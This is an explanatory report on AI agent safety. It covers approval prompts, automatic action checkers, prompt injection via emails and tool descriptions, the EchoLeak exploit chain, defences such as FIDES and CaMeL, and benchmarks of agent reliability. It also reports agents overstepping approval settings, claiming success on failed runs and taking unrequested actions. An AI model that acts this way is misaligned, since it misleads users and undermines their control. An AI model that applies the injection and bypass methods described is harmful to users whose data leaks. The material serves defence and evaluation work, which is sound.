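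In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra permissions. These answers are self-reported, so they may overstate how careful people are.

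### Standing permissions

Some agents let users avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance which actions to allow. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. ChatGPT's chat mode asked every time, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex can approve an action once or that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

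A standing permission often covers more than the user had in mind. For example, "Always allow" for `send_email` lets the agent send any message to anyone. Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command. A safer permission for the office assistant would be "Send emails to attendees at firm.example about meetings I organise, until Friday". Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired of clicking.

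Standing rules didn't improve protection in Yan's study. One group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that these rules sent back to them. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later and without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

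Settings don't always work as their labels suggest. Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Testers should therefore try every setting with a real call.

### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker is a separate model that decides whether an action can go ahead without the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For most other actions, a fast first stage gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If the answer is no, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead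 it to approve something harmful. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

Anthropic made this checker the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026 and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. OpenAI has a similar checker for Codex, which its developers describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

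| Checker | Who tested it | Harmful or out-of-scope actions let through | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, earlier version | Anthropic, on employees' real actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic, on the commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Codex | OpenAI, on invented harmful cases and real user-approved actions | 9.7% | 0.9% |
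| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex | Yang and colleagues | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

The vendors' figures and the independent ones differ so much mainly because they come from different tests. Yang and colleagues used tasks that left out important limits. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only their own. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule forbidding the action was in neither the request nor any earlier tool output, so the checker had no way to apply it.

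When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the checkers let through 8% to 26% of those out-of-scope actions, compared with 67% to 92% without it, and blocked no more than 3% of permitted actions. None of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs with the added sentence. The sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were more precise than most users would write. Still, a user can write "Move only the contract review, and email only its attendees", which helps both the agent and its checker.

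In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. At Anthropic's rates, the checker would miss 17% of the harmful actions and stop 0.4% of the harmless ones. It would let through three or four harmful actions and stop about 17, but it would also stop about 40 harmless ones, so 70% of the actions it stopped would be harmless. People asked to approve every action would read 10,000 prompts and, if they caught 13.6% of the harmful actions, let through about 17. If the user were asked only about the actions the checker flagged,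 they would read about 57 prompts, and almost a third would be about harmful actions.

Anthropic doesn't consider its checker a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high. So the comparison with inattentive users isn't enough to decide whether a checker should approve an email to a client on its own.

### Drafts and delayed sending

An assistant can save the email as a draft, so the user can review and edit the actual recipients and text in the mailbox before sending it. This works well for one email to Dana and Lee, but a user who gets 50 drafts a day may start sending them unread. Drafts can also go unsent, so the assistant should list any that are still waiting.

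With delayed sending, the host holds an email for, say, ten minutes, shows the user a notice with a cancel button, and sends the email unless the user cancels. This saves a click but protects only users who see the notice in time, so it suits routine messages better than confidential ones. The same idea works for deletions, as with Railway's 48-hour delay.

A delay also fits the way experienced users supervise agents. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions and interrupted the agent in 5% of turns. Experienced users did so in more than 40% of sessions and about 9% of turns, respectively. Users can interrupt an action only if they have time, and without a delay an email is sent within a second.

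### Frequent prompts or firmer limits

The case for frequent prompts is that only the user knows some of the limits. No checker could have found most of the missing rules in the study by Yang and colleagues, but a user who saw that the files belonged to a coworker might have objected. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Office tasks also involve fewer actions than coding. Moving Dana's meeting takes three writes, so a prompt for each would be bearable.

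Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval prompts are a security risk because they drive people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration of Codex's use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay within a sandbox and need no review. The checker handles the other 720, and only three end with a question to the user.

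Michael and Roesner favour limits that ordinary code enforces, because a model's decisions are unpredictable and hostile text can influence them. Hossain and colleagues tested one such limit, a program that tracked where data came from and blocked forbidden transfers. It cut one agent's harmful runs from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. The program blocked far more legitimate work when some of the records it needed were missing.

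The evidence supports firm limits on the worst actions, because people miss too many of them for a prompt to be the only protection. It doesn't show that people read more carefully when there are fewer prompts. In Yan's study, a third group saw ten prompts instead of 18 because a model had approved the routine actions. That group approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The content of the prompts probably matters at least as much as their number.

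For Dana's meeting, the host could therefore finish all the searches and then show one prompt with the new time, the full email and the change to the client record. The user makes one decision and can see whether the three changes are consistent. The approval should cover only those exact changes. If somebody books Thursday at 14:00 in the meantime, the host has to show a new prompt.

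## Hostile instructions that arrive through a connector

An approval prompt can catch a model's mistake, but the action it shows may also result from an outsider's instructions. Anyone who can send the user an email or calendar invitation can put text into the model's context window. Security researchers call it prompt injection when that text makes the model follow the sender's instructions.

### Why the model can't tell whose instruction it is reading

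An ordinary database program can keep commands apart from data. If a client's name is "Delete all records", the program passes it to the database as a value, and the database never runs it. A language model has only one input, its context window, which holds the user's message, the tool definitions and every tool result together. Microsoft (2025) attributes the problem to vendors training these models to follow instructions written in everyday language, which is also what makes them useful.

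Hosts label each part of the text with a role, such as "user" or "tool", and vendors train models to give the user's words priority. But the labels are part of the same input, and the priority is a learned tendency that sometimes fails, unlike a rule in code.

The wording of an instruction doesn't show whether the assistant should follow it either. If Lee writes "Please move the contract review to Friday", the user might want the assistant to move the review or only to mention the request. A stranger could write the same sentence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, found that attacks succeed considerably more often when the user's request is vague. If the user asks the assistant to "deal with my email", almost any instruction in the mailbox could be part of the job.

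The hostile text can be in an email, the notes of a calendar invitation, a shared document or a comment field in the client database. An attacker can hide it from the user, for example as white text on a white background, but visible text can work too.

### Hostile results and hostile tool descriptions

A hostile tool description can influence every request, even if the model never calls that tool, because it is in the context window from the start, next to the definitions of legitimate tools. A hostile email reaches the model only when a tool returns it. Tool descriptions are harder to plant, though, because an attacker has to either tamper with a server the user already trusts or get the user to connect a malicious one, while anyone can send an email.

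Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how well attacks through descriptions work. They took 45 live MCP servers with 353 genuine tools and wrote 1,348 test cases with help from language models. Each case combined an ordinary request with one added tool whose description contained hostile instructions. An attack succeeded if the model used one of the genuine tools to do the harm, such as reading a private key. The researchers used three kinds of description:

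- The tool imitates a common function, such as giving the time, and its description demands some other action first. These attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time.
- The tool poses as a background check that has to come before certain actions (26.7%).
- The description gives a false rule for other tools' inputs, such as a different recipient for every email (46.7%).

Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most susceptible of the 20 model configurations, and 36.5% of the time on average. Models hardly ever recognised the attack, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, refused in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the hostile text. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the malicious tool itself. The researchers didn't count this as a success, although it could also do harm.

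Turning on written reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 14% to 42%. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible because they follow instructions better. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and vendors have trained newer ones to resist injection, so the 72.8% figure and this pattern may no longer hold.

The researchers also took hostile text that an older benchmark places in tool results and put it in tool descriptions instead. It succeeded against Qwen3-8B with reasoning 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for text written for descriptions. A model that withstands one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to the other, so developers should test both.

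The review described earlier, of new or changed tool definitions, also helps against hostile descriptions. Annotations don't, because the server that writes the descriptions also writes the annotations. Code that limits who can receive an email works against both routes, because it blocks a wrong address wherever the model got it.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data. The agent can read private data, it takes in content that an attacker may have written, and it can send information to the outside. The office assistant's tools supply all three:

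| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search email | The user's mail | Messages from anyone | |
| Send email | | | Messages to any address |
| List events | Private appointments | Invitations from outsiders | |
| Create or move an event | | | Invitations and notices to guests |
| Read client records | Fees and contacts | Comments that clients typed into a web form | |

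No single row has all three, so someone who reviews the tools one at a time could approve each one and miss the risk of combining them. Suppose a firm lets its assistant read email but not send it. If someone later adds a calendar connector, hostile text in an email could make the assistant invite the attacker to a meeting and put the client's fees in the notes. Administrators should review everything an agent can reach each time they add a connector.

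Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The narrow access described earlier gives partial protection, because the assistant can't read the mailbox and can email only an event's attendees. But an attacker who sends the user an invitation becomes an attendee of that event, so the host should take recipients only from the event the user chose.

Other harm needs fewer ingredients. Hostile text and a tool that deletes events are enough to empty a calendar.

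### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's data to an outsider. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail, files and chats and adding what it finds to the model's context window. The discoverers' account, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes a chain of steps that got past one safeguard after another:

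| What happened | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider emailed an employee | A classifier blocked emails that looked like prompt injection | The email read like advice to a person and never mentioned AI |
| The employee asked Copilot a question, and its search found the email | None | The email covered many common office topics, so many questions led to it |
| Copilot put sensitive data into a web address in its answer | Copilot removed links to outside sites | It missed a less common way of writing them |
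| The browser requested that address to display an image | The browser loaded images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service fetched content from other addresses on request |
| Copilot left the email out of its list of sources | Copilot normally names its sources | The email contained an instruction not to mention it |

The request for the image delivered the data to the attacker's server. Ravia calls this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, however, told Fortune that Copilot scans emails in the background.

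Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the repair took five months, which Gruss considered very long. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected and that customers didn't need to do anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

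Aim has given conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that the team knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations could set Copilot to ignore outside email. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from attention to them, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw and credited the company with reporting it.

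Displaying Copilot's answer was enough to send data out, even without a tool for sending messages. A host should therefore treat links and images in an answer as outgoing messages. Microsoft now uses code to block known ways of sending data out, including images and certain untrusted links, and assumes that some injections will get past its filters. But researchers at the security company Varonis have found more. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw that could let attackers steal emails and sign-in codes, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) dates its disclosure to 4 June. Microsoft patched another in August, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Both attacks used a specially made link instead of an email.

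### Current models against attackers that adapt

The strongest models now resist most attacks written in advance. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

The Google DeepMind researchers then tested attackers that learn from their failures. They built 100 scenarios in which a user asks for one thing, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the model do something unrelated, such as recording a blood pressure reading. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams wrote hostile text for the last tool result, saw how close each attempt came, and shared notes. They had up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows how often each model resisted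 every attempt when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

In the table, one success in 320 attempts counts as a failure to resist, so the results don't show how likely a single hostile email is to work. An outsider who emails a stranger's assistant also doesn't see how close the attempt came to succeeding, but can practise on their own account with the same product and send only the version that worked.

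Two choices in the test made the models look more vulnerable than the products built on them. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and they chose mostly harmless goals, so a model could not detect an attack by recognising that the action was malicious. In a smaller test with Google's outside defences switched on and openly malicious goals, a weaker attacker with 25 attempts at each scenario succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Neither test included a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

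Stronger attackers succeeded far more often. Agents running on weaker models almost never got past Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts, while agents running on Argon itself did so in 13% of scenarios. The Argon agents were better at making the unrelated call look like a necessary step in the user's task.

### Training the model and filtering the text

One defence is to train the model on conversations that contain hostile text until it learns to carry on with the user's task. In *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained answers an input that contains an attack, and the original model scores each token of the answer as if the attack weren't there. These scores show where the answer went wrong, whereas earlier methods gave one score to the whole answer. Adaptive attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against the trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 94.0% for the best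 earlier method.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) instead trains the model to reason about whether each instruction it finds serves the user's task. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded 2.92% of the time on average against one model and 3.75% against another, and the models kept most of their ability to complete tasks. In both studies the researchers tested their own method, and an attacker as strong as Google's swarm might succeed more often.

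A filter is a separate classifier that checks for hostile text before the model reads it. In *AutoDojo*, a classifier called PIGuard stopped every prewritten attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. EchoLeak's email also got past Microsoft's classifier because it didn't resemble the attacks the classifier was built to detect.

The host can also mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, puts random markers around the text, inserts a symbol between its words or encodes all of it. The system prompt then forbids the model to obey anything marked this way. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a stricter system prompt on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that places attacks in tool results. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, and the agent completed 87.7% of its tasks. The same defence had blocked every attack in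 the researchers' own test environment, so a perfect score in one test may not carry over to another.

The study also tested AgentDojo's tool filter, which, before the agent reads any data, selects the tools a task seems to need and withholds the rest. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks.

### Tracking where data came from

Instead of judging whether a text looks hostile, the host can record where it came from and restrict what the agent does after reading it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system at Microsoft and called it FIDES. Every piece of data gets a label with two parts, whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the model has read several pieces, everything it writes gets a combined label:

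- It is trusted only if every piece is trusted.
- Its permitted readers are R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ, the people who may read all the pieces.

Before a tool call runs, code checks that any action with consequences comes from a trusted context. It also checks that everyone who will receive data is permitted to read it.

Suppose the user also asks the assistant to check the mailbox for messages about Dana's meeting. The search returns an outsider's email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the client's fees.

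| The model reads | Label of this item | Combined label |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| The calendar event | Trusted; user, Lee, Dana | Trusted; user, Lee, Dana |
| The client record with the fees | Trusted; user, Lee | Trusted; user, Lee |
| The outsider's email | Untrusted; user, outsider | Untrusted; user |

The model follows the hidden instruction and proposes a tool call that would email the fees to the outsider. The call breaks both rules, because the context is untrusted and the outsider isn't a permitted reader. The code blocks it without having to recognise the attack.

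These labels would also block the legitimate email to Dana and Lee. To avoid this, FIDES stores restricted data in variables, which the model can pass to a tool by name without seeing their contents. If the client record and the outsider's email stay in variables, the combined label remains "trusted; user, Lee, Dana", and the assistant can send the email about the new time. If the assistant needs to know whether a message rules out Thursday, a separate model without tools can read it and answer only "yes" or "no". The outsider might still cause a wrong answer, but a "yes" or "no" can't contain an address or a fee.

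With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues report that, with these rules, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the rules switched off, the extra machinery reduced the number of tasks completed by 6.3%.

The protection depends on correct labels. If an attacker takes over Lee's account and the host trusts all mail from colleagues, the hostile text counts as trusted. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions can be trusted, so an attack like those in MCPTox could get past the rule about trust. The rule about readers would still keep the fees from reaching the outsider.

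A host that can't change the agent's software can apply similar rules from outside. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) checks every file and network operation that leaves the agent's sandbox, including those made by scripts the agent writes itself. If the rules don't settle whether an operation is safe, Kairos holds it back while the agent carries on with a temporary copy. A language model or a person decides later, when the agent's next steps have made the operation's purpose clearer. In AgentDojo, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without Kairos. When Kairos refused every doubtful operation at once, the agent completed only 42.7%, and security didn't measurably improve.

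### Planning before reading

Hostile text can't change a plan that the agent made before reading it. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent into one model that plans and calls tools and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a system from 2025, builds on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
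2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the reading model extracts it and returns it as a value.
4. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and a rule allows or denies each tool call on that basis.

A hostile email can supply a false value to this program, even though it can't add a step. If the user asks the assistant to send the contract to the address in Dana's latest message, an attacker who can alter that message can change the address. The contract would then go to the wrong person even though the plan was correct. The check in step 4 is meant to catch this.

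Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag called `large_client` to "yes", then changes it to "no" if the client's fees are below a certain amount. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only when the program changes it. If the fees are high, the flag stays unmarked, and an email that depends on it can reveal that the fees are high. The second leak comes from automatic retries. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so unlimited retries let an attacker collect the whole secret one fact at a time.

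The researchers built an alternative and verified its tracking with the proof checker Lean. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent withstood all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's rules turned off. Turning those rules on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

Fixing the plan in advance works for a request like the one about Dana, where the user has named every step, but not for "Read Dana's email and do what it asks", because the steps are in the email, which isn't available when the plan is made. Planning in advance is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner has to write the whole plan, with alternatives for what might appear, before anything has appeared on the screen. Hempel and colleagues found that agents restricted to fixed plans as a defence completed almost no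 open-ended tasks.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training (He and colleagues) | 2.9% and 3.8%, adaptive | Most remain |
| Stricter system prompt (*The Same Zero*) | 1.9% | 87.7% completed |
| Withholding tools (*The Same Zero*) | 0.0% | 25.0% completed |
| Tracking inside the agent (FIDES) | None | 8% to 16% more than a basic agent |
| Tracking at the sandbox (Kairos) | 2.7% | 85.1% completed, against 82.7% undefended |
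| Separate planning and reading (Garby and colleagues) | 0.2% | About the same as CaMeL without its rules |

The tests used different models, tasks and attacks, so small differences between the rows mean little. The large loss from withholding tools is a more reliable finding.

### Better models or limits outside them

Some of the evidence suggests that better models could make outside limits unnecessary. Against the same attackers, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 34%. Limits can also block legitimate work. When *aiAuthZ* (2026) allowed a banking agent to pay only known payees, the agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks instead of 100%, because the rule blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. One of the two models in that test had resisted every attack without the rule, so the rule didn't make it any safer in the test.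 But the test had only 20 cases per condition and used prewritten attacks, so it can't show that the model would resist a determined attacker.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view. It treats injection in an agent with tools as a question of what the agent is allowed to do, which inspecting the text can't settle. It cites a study of twelve defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Attackers who knew how the defences worked got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The paper also criticises how developers have tested the defences it favours, which limit the agent from outside the model. They have mostly used attacks that existed before the defence, so the low attack success rates they report may not last either.

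A limit enforced outside the model can guarantee safety only against the actions its rule covers. The allowlist in *The Same Zero* checked the recipient of each payment, but a hostile instruction to change the account's password got through because a password change has no recipient. Rules also can't decide everything in advance, so Kairos leaves some decisions to a model, which hostile text could also mislead.

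It is safer to limit the most harmful actions in code, because an attacker can target many users. If a model resists 99.9% of hostile emails and an attacker sends one to each of 100,000 users, about 100 attacks will succeed. A rule in code that restricts recipients blocks every message to a forbidden address, provided the rule has no gaps. Microsoft's guidance for developers also advises designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Better models still matter, because they stop many attacks that the rules don't cover and leave fewer for the limits to catch.

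For Dana's meeting, the host can limit the email's recipients, keep client records out of its text and block outside images in the assistant's answers. These measures would make it hard for a hostile email to get the fees to an outsider, but it might still lead the assistant to propose Friday instead of Thursday. The approval prompt should therefore show which outside messages the assistant read before proposing the change.

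## Testing whether the agent is reliable enough to use

Checks, limits and approval prompts each stop some mistakes. To find out how many remain, a firm has to run the whole assistant many times on made-up calendars, mailboxes and client records. It also needs a program, called a grader, that marks each run as a success or a failure.

### Grading the calendar as well as the answer

A grader that reads only the agent's answer will pass many failed runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs of simulated customer service by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent told the customer that the job was done. The figure was only 3% for telecom, perhaps because the simulated customer could check the result there. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) found the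 same problem in simulated office work, where Claude Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failed runs and Gemini in 91%.

Having a second model read the transcript does little to catch false successes. Advani measured how often a model judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. None of the five judges scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished.

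The grader should therefore compare the outside systems before and after the run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated shops and airlines, works this way. A run passes only if the final database is identical to the intended one and the agent's messages contain the information the user asked for. Both checks matter for Dana's meeting, because the assistant could move it to 14:00 but tell the user it is at 15:00.

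A simple rule covers missing changes and unwanted ones. If C is the set of changes the agent made, R the changes the task requires and A the changes it allows, the final state is correct when

R ⊆ C ⊆ A.

For Dana's meeting, set R contains the new start time, one message about it to each attendee and the new date in the client record. Set A also contains harmless extras, such as a leftover draft. Sending Dana a second email or changing another client's record is outside A, so either one fails the run.

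Agents often make unwanted changes. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a test with calendars, notes, reminders and email, 95.4% of failed runs had missing, incomplete or misdirected writes, and 44.1% had spurious outputs. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes agents that carry out the expected actions correctly but then do something nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute after ordering a replacement card.

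Some graders check for particular side effects. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to announce a sale to the right team. Three of the six conditions require that other teams not receive the announcement, so an agent can't pass by emailing everybody. Such a list catches only the side effects its author foresaw. Comparing all the data before and after the task also catches unforeseen ones. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) notes that the benchmark AppWorld tests for unintended changes in its nine simulated apps.

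Counting side effects can lower a model's score considerably. In Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, an independent version of Zapier's test, Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives but scored 79.3% once violations of the task's limits counted against it. Some much weaker models had almost no violations, probably because they did very little, so a low number of violations is reassuring only if the agent also completes its tasks.

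This grading method accepts any sequence of calls that produces the right result. A grader that required a fixed list of calls would fail an assistant for looking up the client record before the meeting, even though that order is safer.

But checking only the final state of the database misses some failures. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without the confirmation that the shop's policy requires and still leave the database correct. Advani cites a study that found such breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on *τ-bench*. An agent could also read a confidential record without changing the database. The grader should therefore also check the log of calls against a few firm rules, such as getting approval before sending an email.

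### Measuring consistency with pass^k

Someone who asks the assistant to move meetings every week needs it to work every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over tasks. If a tester runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The tester then averages it over all tasks.

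Suppose the assistant moves Dana's meeting correctly in 6 of 8 runs:

| Attempts that must all succeed (k) | Groups with only successes | All groups | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 2 | 15 | 28 | 54% |
| 4 | 15 | 70 | 21% |

Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%. That shortcut overstates reliability on average, because a lucky test raises the result by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Also, after only eight runs of one task, the true success rate for a single attempt could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%, so a useful test needs many tasks.

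A similar measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same eight runs, pass@4 is 100%, because any four include at least two successes. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can run several versions of the code and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit sending email, where each attempt sends a real message.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs on each of two tasks averages 75% and has a pass^4 of 21%. An agent that succeeds in all eight runs of one task and four of eight on the other also averages 75%, but its pass^4 is 51%. The firm could let the second agent do the task it always completed and withhold the other.

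### What current benchmarks show

When *τ-bench* appeared in 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt. When given eight attempts at each task, it succeeded every time on fewer than 25% of them. Leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of tasks in the older areas, such as retail. In March 2026 Sierra, which makes the benchmark and sells customer-service agents, released a successor, *τ³-Bench*. It adds a banking area in which the agent has to find the rules in 698 documents. Banking tasks take 9.5 tool calls on average.

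In Sierra's first measurements on the banking tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 9.3% on all four of four attempts. GPT-5.5 later raised these to 37.4% and 20.6%. If every task had the same 37.4% chance of success, only 2% would succeed four times in a row, so the model must complete some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Artificial Analysis' *τ-Banking Benchmark* now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3% and Grok 4.6 second with 50.7%, but it doesn't report how many tasks they complete on all four attempts. Even when given the right documents, the best model in March completed only about 40% of tasks, so searching for them is only part of the difficulty.

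*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work closer to the office assistant's, with 173 tasks in simulated versions of personal applications such as Slack, Notion, Instagram and email. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 41.5% of the steps right, judged by the resulting data, and no agent reached 50% overall. Only 10.4% of the best agent's tasks scored above 80% on a second measure that gave partial credit. When a user asked one agent to message a supervisor, it didn't look up the supervisor's account and sent the message to an invented recipient in a different application.

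In Wang and colleagues' results for tasks with a single application, four of the 13 models did best on email and the other nine on social media, although they write that email tasks went best for most models. Email produced the highest score, 53.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but Grok-4 scored 5.7% on the same tasks. Most of the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

A firm can also generate tests from its own MCP servers, using a method that Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, developed:

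1. A model writes realistic user goals from the servers' tool definitions.
2. An agent pursues each goal on the live servers, with any server that can write running in a sandbox. Software records the successful runs.
3. A model turns each recording into a list of required effects, the tools that can produce each one, and forbidden effects.
4. The tested agent attempts the task three times against the recorded replies, and code checks its calls and their results. All three attempts must pass.

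The researchers use recordings because live data changes. When they repeated earlier runs on the live servers, only 33% of completed calls returned the same result.

Researchers tested 24 models on 750 tasks from 121 servers. Each model solved between 7% and 51% of the tasks, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. The success rate fell from 39% for tasks with one or two linked calls to 13% for those with five or more. For the strongest models, requiring three successes instead of one lowered the score by 7 to 8 percentage points.

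These scores probably understate what the agents can do. An agent fails if it takes a valid route that the recording doesn't contain, and it can fail for asking a sensible question. Human reviewers of one model's runs agreed with the grader in 74% of all cases, and in about 95% of the cases the grader had passed. Only 12% of the tasks change anything on a server, so the results mostly measure how well agents find information, rather than how safely they make changes. The test included no top model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

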